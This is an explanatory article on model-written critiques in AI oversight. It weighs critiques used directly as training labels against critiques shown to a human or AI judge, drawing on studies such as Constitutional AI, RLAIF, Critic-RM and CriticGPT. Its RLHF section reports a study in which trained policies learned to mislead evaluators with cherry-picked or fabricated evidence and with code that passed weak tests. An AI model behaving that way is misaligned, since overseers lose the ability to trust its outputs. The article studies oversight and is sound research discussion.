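# Model-written critiques in AI oversight: training labels or evidence for a judge

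## What a model-written critique is and how it can be used

A model-written critique is an AI model's written assessment of what, if anything, is wrong with an answer, with reasons. The answer may come from the same model or a different one. For example, a critique might point out that a summary leaves out the main character, or identify the line of a program that crashes on an empty input. AI developers want critiques because they have far more answers than people to assess them, and because some answers are too hard for most people to assess.

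Developers can let a critique decide whether an answer counts as good, and train a model on that decision. Or they can give the critique to a person or a second model who reads it, perhaps checks it, and then decides. Critics make mistakes in both cases, but in the first the mistakes go directly into the training labels, while in the second they reach a judge who may catch them.

### Where human feedback runs short

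Much of the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant relies on human opinion. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from those rankings to score answers. The wider the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely people should be to prefer the higher-scoring one. The reward model then replaces people as the judge during training, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.

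In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a question. A reward model or a judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scored answers more likely and the worse-scored ones less likely. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, of which three score 1 and five score 0. The algorithm subtracts the average score, 0.375, from each score, divides by the spread of the scores, and pushes the three up by about 1.3 units and the five down by about 0.8. If all eight score the same, the policy learns nothing from the group. The calculation uses only the scores, so if a bad answer wrongly gets a high score, the algorithm strengthens it as much as it would a good answer with that score.

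(The word "critic" has an older sense in this field. In what textbooks call actor-critic methods, the critic is a model that estimates how much reward to expect, and it writes nothing. Writers on oversight use the word for a model that writes critiques.)

Developers can score a sum against its known result and a program by whether it passes its tests. Medical advice, literature reviews and research plans have no such answer key, so someone has to judge their quality, which takes a lot of work. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, a 2026 study of chatbot transcripts, reports that thoroughly reviewing a single transcript can take extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance.

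Appearances can also sway human judgment. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators tended to judge dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible, and they missed errors because the answers were fluent and long.

Training can make this worse, because it rewards a policy whenever its answers look right to whoever scores them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people assess answers from the same policy before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. The evaluators had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten minutes for a program. Their approval rate was 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points higher after RLHF across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that they accepted (their false-positive rate)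 rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one set-up. The policy had learned to argue with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write. The models were small by present standards, and the time limits surely caused some of the evaluators' errors, though people who label data professionally also work under time limits.

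Scalable oversight tries to address this problem through methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully evaluate unaided. The term has two definitions. The older one, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces to Amodei and colleagues in 2016, concerns making good use of limited human oversight. The other, from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), concerns supervising systems that may outdo their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. A critic that saves a competent reviewer time helps with the first problem. The second is harder because the reviewer must learn something from the critique that they could not have found alone and still be able to tell whether it is true.

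*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) notes that confirming that a particular line of code contains a bug is easier than finding the bug. A person may therefore be able to assess a critique even when they could not assess the answer. This holds better for some kinds of work than others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that when a protocol breaks a hard research question into smaller ones, some of those still require judgment, such as how much weight to give an experiment. Breaking up the question helps only if people can judge the smaller questions more reliably than the whole.

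To test an oversight method, researchers need cases where somebody knows the right answer. Bowman and colleagues develop a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenters choose a task on which the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result. Most of this remains laboratory work, and *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a frontier AI developer using such protocols in production.

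### Critique, verdict and score

The critic writes the critique. The judge, a person or a model, issues the verdict, which may be "right" or "wrong", a mark out of ten, or a choice between two answers. Often one model does both jobs in a single reply, and much of the literature then calls the whole reply a judgment. The two parts can still be separated, and Saunders and colleagues trained their models on them as separate tasks. In one of their examples, the question asks for the setting of a story about a quiet king, and the answer is a medieval kingdom. The verdict is that this answer is flawed. The critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. A second verdict is that the critique is valid and helpful. The revised answer then places the kingdom in Minecraft.

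A numerical score doesn't require any of that text. Researchers can calculate one from the probabilities a model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next output. Saunders and colleagues divide the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two, so if "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" of 0.2, the score is 0.75. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a judge that writes out its verdict with one scored from these probabilities. Its formula, a logistic function of the difference between the two log-probabilities, gives the same ratio.

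Scores can also come from adding up verdicts. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain, with a weight on each item. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judge decides whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is the total weight of the items met divided by the total of the positive weights. An answer that meets two items weighted 5 and 2 but misses one weighted 3 scores 0.7. The judge may have written a paragraph on each item, but the score includes none of that text.

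A good verdict can come with a poor critique. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second of two responses, partly because the first ran over the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also picked the second response. The larger model, o3, had checked the length and the product name, and its reasons matched three of the experts' four. The smaller model praised the second response for its emoji and for describing itself as under 100 characters, and matched none. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. A reason the experts did not list may still be sound, so this figure measures agreement with people more than truth. In the advertisement case, though, o3-mini's reasons plainly omit an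 important check, whether each response met the length limit.

Training on verdicts alone cannot distinguish those two judgments. *Judging the Justification* (2026) tries to solve this problem by ranking judgments with the same correct verdict according to the quality of their reasons. How much the difference matters depends on the use. On this item, o3-mini did as well as o3 as a source of labels. For a person with three minutes to spare, its advice would have been worse than no help, because its remark about the character limit could be mistaken for an actual check.

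Conversely, Saunders and colleagues found signs that a model can score an answer as flawed but fail to describe the flaw, and they saw no clear trend of this gap shrinking in larger models. A critique's existence also doesn't show that an answer is flawed, because their models produced critiques on demand even for perfect answers.

Much of what researchers know about AI labels comes from judges that write no critique, so applying those results to critiques needs an argument. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, study what a policy picks up from its judge, using AI judges that return a probability that a short factual answer is correct. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks a judge whether the solution to a maths problem ends in the right answer and computes the reward from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

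Once a critique has been turned into a label, the training algorithm receives a number, and a wrong number does the same harm whether or not a critique preceded it. Findings about how policies respond to wrong labels should therefore apply fairly well to labels from critiques. But writing a critique may change which labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, judges that wrote one afterwards, and judges that gave only a verdict. Policies trained with judges that wrote the critique afterwards had the highest average score in 12 of 16 comparisons, though many of the margins were no larger than the variation between runs. One explanation they offer is that when a weak judge writes a mistaken critique first, the mistake leads it to a wrong verdict. That cannot explain the advantage over judges that wrote no critique, which must come from the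 wording of the instructions or from chance, since a critique written after the verdict cannot have shaped it. Error rates, and the kinds of answer on which errors occur, still need to be measured separately for critics that write.

### Three uses

A critique serves as a label when the training process treats its finding as true without further checks. If the critic reports a flaw, the answer gets a low reward or is removed from the training data. The best-known related method is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model on its own judgments under a written set of principles. Using critiques as labels is attractive because no one has to read anything, but this also means no one is in a position to notice when the critic invents a flaw.

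The second use is as advisory evidence. The critique goes to a judge, who may check, discount or reject it, as when Saunders and colleagues showed critiques to people looking for flaws in summaries. The judge's verdict may well become a training label afterwards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), models argue over an answer before a weaker judge, whose decision supplies the reward. An advisory critique can therefore still affect training, but only through a judge who can reject it, though the judge may not use that power.

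Critiques can also guide revision. The policy receives the critique and writes a new answer, without needing to be updated. Zhang and colleagues had each of two judges choose one to three items from a fixed list of eight kinds of improvement and write feedback based on them. After a single revision, the average score rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, as graded by a separate, stronger model. One of the two judges produced the larger improvement in every matched comparison.

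Saunders and colleagues had reached a more guarded result four years earlier. Revisions based on a critique appeared to beat revisions made without one only when the critique was the one the model scored as most helpful out of several. Small models did very badly when they had to revise every answer, including those that didn't need it. The usual safeguard is to compare the new answer with the old one and keep the better, which again requires a judge.

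When a critique is used to guide a revision, the revision can also be used to grade the critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tries three rewards for training critics. The first scores the critique itself, for instance on whether it is specific and faithful to the answer. The second depends only on whether a judge finds the revised answer better than the first (1), about equal (0.5) or worse (0), regardless of what the critique says. The third considers the critique and the revision together. A critic trained on the second reward could get full reward for a false critique that happened to prompt a good revision. That may be harmless if the critique goes only to the policy, but a high score on this reward would be poor evidence that the critic is fit to advise a judge.

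### One hundred answers

An invented example shows how the same mistakes affect the first two uses. Suppose a policy has written 100 answers, of which 30 are flawed and 70 are sound. A critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones. That makes 24 correct flags and 14 false ones, so 63% of the flags are correct. The critic misses the other six flawed answers.

| What happens to the 38 flags | Sound answers penalised | Flawed answers passed | Checks |
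|---|---|---|---|
| Each flag becomes the label | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| A judge checks each flag and decides rightly nine times in ten | 1.4 | 8.4 | 38 |
| A judge defers to every flag | 14 | 6 | 38, in name only |

The careful judge upholds one in ten of the 14 false flags, so 1.4 sound answers are still penalised. The same judge wrongly dismisses one in ten of the 24 correct flags, so 2.4 flawed answers pass in addition to the six that the critic missed, making 8.4 in total. Checking the 38 flags reduces total errors from 20 to 9.8. The judge who defers to the critic gives the same result as the labels, but with the added cost of a judge.

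However, checking the flags lets more flawed answers through than using them unchecked as labels. If passing a flawed answer were more than about five times as bad as penalising a sound one, the unchecked labels would be better, even with this judge. If both errors count equally, the judge improves on the labels only by being right about more than 63% of the flags, which is the share of flags that are correct. Checking flags also cannot recover the six flawed answers that the critic never flagged.

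The figures also change as the policy improves. If only 10 of the 100 answers were flawed, the same critic would raise 8 correct flags and 18 false ones, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right. Labels from an unchanged critic therefore penalise more good answers as the policy produces more of them.

Nine in ten is a generous assumption about the judge. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised a false alarm on 10% of the correct ratings. Rating videos is a different task from checking critiques, so these rates are only a rough substitute. With them, the example ends with 7.8 sound answers penalised and 8.4 flawed ones passed, so 38 checks would remove fewer than four of the 20 errors. This result also assumes that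 a judge who spots a bad flag acts on it. The experts in *EduPanel* revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI judge was wrong, and 17% where it was right.

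## The case for using AI judgments as training labels

The first argument for AI labels is that they cost less. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimate that a preference label from a language model costs less than a tenth of one from a human annotator. A developer who can afford 10,000 human comparisons could get more than 100,000 from a model for the same money, and get them sooner. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) for tasks where human annotations are scarce, expensive or inconsistent.

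Human labels are also less reliable than they may seem. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that people agreed on the better summary only 73–77% of the time in a widely used set of summary comparisons from OpenAI. Poor instructions can make the labels worse. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explain that Anthropic's earlier assistant kept avoiding sensitive questions because the crowdworkers who compared its answers had rewarded evasion. To correct this kind of fault with human labels, a developer has to write new instructions and pay for the comparisons again, whereas with AI labels the developer can edit a sentence in the model's instructions and rerun the labelling.

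Another argument for AI labels is that the principles behind them are easier to inspect than a large set of human comparisons. Nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out their combined effect, even when a company publishes them, but a page of principles is short enough to publish, dispute and amend. On this view, people's judgment is more useful for writing the principles than for ranking answers one by one.

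### Constitutional AI: critiques and revisions

Most of this argument goes back to Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels for harm. Their method uses written critiques in the first of its two stages and AI labels in the second, and this separation affects what the results can support.

The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which would therefore help with almost anything. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, of which crowdworkers wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then use a fixed instruction to have the model explain how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi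 invades their privacy and may be against the law. With a second instruction, they have the model rewrite its answer, and it now advises against hacking the wifi.

The model went through this cycle four times for each prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh model to produce text like the revisions from every round. They also trained it on ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

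In this stage, the critique guides a revision, and the revision becomes the training text. No step treats the critique as a verdict. That is fortunate, because when the researchers read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, they found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

One of their examples concerns a request for tips on stealing from a grocery store. By the second revision, the answer calls theft unethical and illegal and suggests food banks. The third critique says the answer should mention that theft is illegal, though it already does. The fourth says that talk of the law may be too intense for young children, although no children appear in the conversation. The final revision therefore leaves out the point about the law, even though it is true and relevant.

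Even so, the revisions became less harmful from round to round, according to a reward model trained on human comparisons, while their helpfulness scores fell. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for revisions without a critique. Smaller models did better with the critique, but it made no noticeable difference for larger ones. The researchers kept it mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

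If a large model revises about as well without a critique, the accuracy of the critique can't have contributed much to the revision. A model told to remove harmful content can apparently do that whether or not it has described the harm correctly. Successful revisions are therefore a poor reason to trust the same critiques as labels, since a false finding would then deny a sound answer its reward.

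### Constitutional AI: the labels

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one principle, again drawn from a set of 16. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". In the basic version, the feedback model writes no critique. The researchers turn its probabilities for "A" and "B" into a label, such as 0.75 in favour of A, in the same way as Saunders and colleagues scored "Yes" against "No".

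The researchers combined 182,831 of these AI labels for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a single reward model, which they call a preference model, on the mixture. They then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. The AI labels replaced human labels only for harmlessness, and people still judged helpfulness.

A reward model of this kind usually treats the probability that A is better as

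P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

Training adjusts the scores until the formula's output is close to the labels. A label of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the two scores, and a label of 0.99 to a gap of about 4.6, so the feedback model's confidence matters as well as its choice. In the basic version, that confidence was fairly well calibrated (choices made with 75% probability were right about three times in four), and labels that kept the probabilities worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1.

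Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before choosing, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. This is the closest the paper comes to using a critique as a label. Written reasoning made the larger models' choices significantly more accurate on 438 pairs of answers that the researchers had written and ranked themselves. Averaging over five samples of reasoning improved accuracy slightly more. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

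But the reasoning usually ended by naming the better answer, and the model then gave that answer a probability close to 1. Training on these labels pushed policies towards more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped every label to between 40% and 60%. A label of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of only 0.4 between the two answers' scores, less than a tenth of the gap for 0.99. Written reasoning had made the model's choices more accurate but its confidence nearly worthless, so the researchers kept the choices and discarded most of the confidence. Anyone who turns critiques into labels today would benefit from checking for the same effect.

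### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers tested the models in conversations where two models replied at each turn and the crowdworker chose the better reply. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Models from the second stage scored significantly higher on harmlessness than models from the first stage and models trained on human labels for harm. They lost little helpfulness. Written reasoning made them slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

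The comparison behind this apparent win for AI labels over human ones was uneven. The test instructions told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels were collected earlier, under instructions that asked only which answer was more harmless, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that those labels probably rewarded evasion. The crowdworkers therefore marked down the model trained on the earlier labels for behaviour it had learned from them. A fair test would have used human labels collected under the new instructions.

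Still, the episode supports the argument about amendment. The researchers could add a new standard to their principles with little effort, while the old human data still reflected the old standard. After too much training, some models became harsh or began adding stock reassurance to their replies. One told a user who asked whether white people are superior that the idea is false and harmful, and then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers again changed their principles, rewriting some to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers. They report the impression that behaviour improved, but give no measurement.

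### Beyond harmlessness

It is easier to tell whether AI labels can replace human ones when the source of the labels is the main difference. Lee and colleagues made that comparison in 2023 on summaries of Reddit posts, dialogue meant to be helpful, and dialogue meant to be harmless. Google's PaLM 2 Large supplied the AI labels, and the policy was the smallest model they used from the same family. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. People then judged the trained policies.

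| Task and measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time. On the first two tasks, people who compared the two trained policies directly had no significant preference between them. Both policies wrote longer answers than the starting model, and length can sway evaluators, but their advantage over it remained after a correction for length.

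These results are more striking because the AI labels often differed from the human ones. With the best instructions Lee and colleagues found, the labeller agreed with the human annotator on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpful dialogues and 72% of harmless ones. They compare the 78% favourably with the 73–77% agreement between people. That comparison is a little generous, because they measured the labeller only on summary pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, and those were presumably easier.

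A much weaker labeller produced a policy that did nearly as well. This labeller was the same size as the policy and agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs, but people preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time. The figure for the policy trained with the large labeller was 71%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then removed the reward model. Instead, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 7.1, which is then rescaled. On summaries, people preferred this policy to the one trained through a reward model 60% of the time, probably because a reward model learns from the policy's early answers and becomes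 less reliable as the policy moves away from them. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, yet people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

This is about the strongest early evidence for using AI labels. The judge was no more capable than the policy and often disagreed with human annotators, yet training on its judgments led the policy to write answers that people preferred. But ordinary people could assess these tasks unaided, and the final test again measured human preference. If the AI labeller and the human evaluators both overrate confident or fluent text, training will make the policy produce more of it and the evaluators will mistake this for progress, much as happened in the RLHF experiments by Wen and colleagues.

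### Reward models that write a critique first

In the experiments so far, the policy's reward came from a model that wrote nothing. Some newer reward models write a critique and then base the score on it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe one, Meta's Critic-RM, in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. They argue that a model trained only to produce a score makes poor use of what it has learned about language, and that it therefore needs more data and is easier to exploit.

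Good critiques to train on are hard to find. Earlier projects took them from a stronger model, which is expensive and doesn't help a developer whose model is already the strongest. Yu and colleagues have the model write its own critiques, then filter them using pairs of answers where the better one is already known. Which answer is better is determined mostly by human preferences, and in mathematics by an answer key.

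The model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. Suppose the better answer receives scores of 8, 7 and 6, and the worse one 7, 6 and 5. The better answer has the higher average, 7 against 6, so the pair stays in the training data. If the worse answer had the higher average, the pair would be removed. The model then improves the remaining critiques, either by merging each answer's critiques into a summary or by grading them and keeping the best.

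The model is trained first to write critiques and only in the final pass through the data to predict scores, because reward models tend to overfit when trained on the same pairs repeatedly. The finished model writes a critique, then uses it and the answer to produce a score. It can also write several critiques and average the resulting scores.

Critic-RM was 3.7–7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and AI judges across the benchmarks, and its critiques improved accuracy by 2.5–3.2% when models used them to correct faulty reasoning. This is better evidence for using critiques as labels than *Constitutional AI* offers, because Critic-RM's critiques demonstrably feed into its scores. However, its filter only compares those scores with the known ranking and doesn't check the reasons, so a critique that praises the right answer for a quality it lacks can pass, much as o3-mini picked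 the right advertisement for poor reasons. The later grading step might catch such a critique, but the same model writes and grades the critiques.

Critic-RM also relies on human preferences and answer keys to determine which answer is better. Its results support adding critiques to a reward model that already has such labels, but they don't show what would happen without those labels.

### Self-rewarding models and rubrics

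Some methods drop the separate judge. In the self-rewarding approach of Yuan and colleagues (2024), as Yu and colleagues describe it, a model ranks its own answers during training, and the rankings supply its reward. This is attractive because the judge can improve along with the policy. Bai and colleagues had said that AI supervision of very capable systems requires the supervisor's abilities to keep pace with those of the model it supervises.

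Their other condition was that the supervisor must stay aligned with its developers' goals, which is harder to ensure with self-rewarding models than with a fixed judge. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues where one model was both judge and starting policy, the judge stayed fixed while the policy changed. When the updated model also judges the next round, a mistaken preference from one round can affect which responses are rewarded in the next.

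Rubrics make the judge's standards more explicit. Each rubric covers a single task, whereas a constitution applies the same principles to every prompt. The judge checks each item in the rubric separately, such as whether an answer to a medical question mentions a particular drug interaction, rather than deciding which answer is better overall. The weighted items add up to a reward.

Scoring rubric items separately limits the damage from a single mistake. On a rubric with items weighted 5, 3 and 2, a wrong verdict on the smallest item shifts the reward by 0.2, whereas a wrong choice between two answers reverses the label. Disagreement is also more productive, because a doctor who thinks an item has too much weight can change the number. The disadvantage is that someone has to write a rubric for every task, whereas *Constitutional AI* needed only sixteen principles for 182,831 prompts. If a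 model also writes the rubrics, AI judgment enters the reward twice. Whoever writes them, a policy may learn to satisfy the items without giving a good answer.

### How Anthropic uses its constitution now

Constitutional AI has remained in use after the models in the original paper. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It replaced a list of separate principles with a long document that explains the company's reasons and keeps absolute rules for a few high-stakes cases.

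Claude uses its constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings clearly derive from the second stage in the 2022 paper. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) considers creating and grading training data a more important use of such documents than giving them to a model as instructions. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and helped write Claude's constitution, but was speaking for himself.

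Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, told Lawfare that for supervised learning, Anthropic can have the model generate a relevant conversation, give it the full constitution, and ask it to think about what the constitution would recommend. She said the model can also receive the full constitution during reinforcement learning.

Publication brings some of the benefits claimed in the argument. Carlsmith points out that it lets people outside the company tell whether a behaviour is intended or a fault, and that writing everything down in one place forces the company to notice where its aims conflict. But the new format weakens another part of the argument. Anthropic accepts in *Claude's Constitution* that clear rules make violations easier to identify, and that relying on judgment gives up some predictability and transparency.

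In 2022 a sceptical reader could look up the one principle behind a label and ask whether the choice was reasonable. A ranking that weighs many considerations from a long document is harder to audit, because two careful readers could reach different answers without either being plainly wrong. Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that the constitution gives little information about how Anthropic uses it in training. The company's announcement gives no figure for how many rankings come from Claude or how often a person checks one.

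### What the argument has to assume

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another with the probability that an AI would. The result then depends on how closely the AI's probabilities match the human ones and how any bias in them affects the policy. The substitution is safe only if the AI judge's errors are few, random, or caught before they do harm.

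A developer can't assume that AI labels contain few mistakes. The AI labellers in Lee and colleagues' study disagreed with human annotators on a fifth to a third of pairs. Human annotators make mistakes too, so the AI may have been right in some of those cases, and newer models are far more capable. But developers also want AI labels for much harder work, where mistakes are more likely and more difficult to spot. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

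The case is strongest if the AI's errors are frequent but follow no pattern. Suppose a reward model learns which of two kinds of answer is better from many independent comparisons, each labelled correctly with probability p. The number of comparisons needed for a given level of reliability is proportional to p(1 − p)/(p − 0.5)². This is 3 for a labeller who is right 75% of the time and 5.25 for one who is right 70% of the time, so the less accurate labeller needs 1.75 times as many comparisons. If each of its labels costs a tenth as much, the total cost is still less than a fifth as high. This could explain how a labeller that agreed with people only 63% of the time trained a decent policy.

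If the errors follow a pattern, the calculation no longer applies. When a labeller regularly marks down correct answers because they are short, more labels only strengthen the reward model's bias against short answers. Even a narrow pattern could have broad effects. In Claude's Constitution, Anthropic gives the example of training a model always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Anthropic worries that the model would learn more generally to put covering itself ahead of the needs of the person it is talking to. A judge with a mild preference for such advice could have the same effect through thousands of labels that each look harmless.

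The remaining option is to catch the judge's errors in time. Anthropic seems to rely on this at least in part, since Claude's Constitution describes AI training as far from perfect and says that people must be able to find and correct a model's mistaken views before they spread. But Bai and colleagues noted in 2022 that a method that needs less human feedback also makes it easier to release a model that people have not thoroughly tested or observed. AI labels are cheap largely because people read fewer answers, so a developer who counts on catching the judge's errors has to spend some of the savings on having people read more of them.

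## The case for showing critiques to a judge who decides

Advisory critiques can help human judges check more work in the same time. The critic flags a suspected flaw, and the judge only has to decide whether it is real.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is in a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiques code, flagged this as insecure, partly because another folder could be given a similar name. A reviewer could read the program several times without noticing the fault, but can confirm it within seconds of reading the comment, because the path /safedir-old/passwords begins with /safedir but leads to a different folder. CriticGPT also criticized the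 program for opening files only for reading. The reviewer can dismiss this just as quickly, since the request didn't mention writing to files. If both comments had been used as labels, the quibble would also have counted against the program.

### Why checking might be easier

Saunders and colleagues support the argument with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies computational problems by how much work they take. A model trained on people's demonstrations of good answers learns only tasks that people can do themselves. If people judge its answers instead, it can also learn tasks where they recognise a good answer but couldn't have produced it. Critiques extend the range of tasks further. If an answer is good when no valid critique of it exists, a model can search for critiques and the judge only has to recognise whether a particular critique is valid.

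In principle, another model could critique the critiques, and so on. Jan Leike, a co-author of both the Saunders and the McAleese papers, argues in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that evaluating an answer should be easier than writing it, and that help from an AI should make evaluating easier still, including evaluating the AI that helps.

The judge also protects the training data from the critic's mistakes. Saunders and colleagues point out that a critic can be useful without always being right, because an invalid critique mainly wastes the judge's time.

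All of this assumes that the critic finds the flaw and that the judge can tell a true critique from a false one. Saunders and colleagues accept that the judge can fail at this. For example, a proposal for dealing with climate change raises hard economic questions, which may depend on climate predictions that are no easier to check. They also warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

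The argument is also in some tension with the longer-term plan. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the hope of building assistants that people can trust with all the cognitive work of evaluation, leaving people free to communicate their preferences. But a judge who does none of that work cannot reject a false critique.

### Eight critiques of a summary

Saunders and colleagues tested the idea on summaries that cover one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. OpenAI's contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles, and also wrote critiques of models' summaries. The researchers trained GPT-3-style models to imitate all of this work. One model learned to write both summaries and critiques, so when writing critiques it should have been able to recognise any flaw that it could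 recognise when writing summaries.

In the main experiment, contractors listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find, with no time limit. Some worked alone. Others were also shown eight critiques from the best model, with duplicates removed, ordered by the model's ratings of their helpfulness. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. The summaries came from the model, from people doing an honest job, or from people who deliberately hid a flaw.

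With the critiques, contractors found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54% without critiques, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The largest increases were in the minor flaws and omissions they found, but they also found more major flaws and inaccuracies. In an earlier trial, contractors found 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight.

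A longer list of flaws is only an improvement if the flaws are real. The contractors edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, and someone who sees eight plausible critiques might accept a few bad ones. The deliberately misleading summaries help check for this, because their writers had recorded the flaw they hid and also judged whether each critique from the other contractors was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Contractor alone | Contractor with critiques |
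|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid complaints per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The last row is calculated from the two rows above it. The share of complaints that were valid barely changed, which Saunders and colleagues take as reassurance that the critiques weren't simply misleading people. But contractors made more complaints when they saw critiques, so they also made more invalid ones, about one for every two additional valid ones. The critiques helped these judges find more of the hidden flaws, but the judges still missed more than half of them.

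The task was also easy, taking people about ten minutes. Leike writes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that helping human evaluators was easier than he expected, and suggests that the contractors may not have been very careful. The critic had learned from the same pool of contractors, so it may have helped partly by reminding people of things they would have noticed if they had been more careful. That help is still useful, but supervising work beyond human ability would require much more.

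### Choosing between two answers

RLHF usually needs people to choose between two answers, and Saunders and colleagues had first tried critiques on that task. They treated the combined opinion of five unaided people as the truth and tested whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small and could have been noise. They abandoned the set-up because it needed far more labelling to show an effect.

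Another of their figures seems to weaken the argument. Contractors agreed about 75% of the time both on which of two critiques was more helpful and on which of two answers was better. If critiques are much easier to evaluate than answers, people might be expected to agree about them more often. But ranking two valid critiques is partly a matter of taste, and the argument only requires people to recognise whether a critique is valid.

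### Larger models as critics

A critic stays useful only if it keeps up with the model it critiques. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned models of five sizes and had each one critique its own summaries. The larger models wrote better summaries: contractors found nothing wrong with over 30% of those from the best models, compared with less than 15% for the worst. The remaining flaws were harder to critique, but the larger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often. Their ability to critique had therefore improved faster than the flaws had become harder to find.

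This is encouraging, but the trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition and logic puzzles, and the researchers see no strong reason to think it is fundamental. They trained their models only by imitation and didn't know whether the trend would hold if both the policy and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. Their best critic was also less helpful than a human one.

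### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

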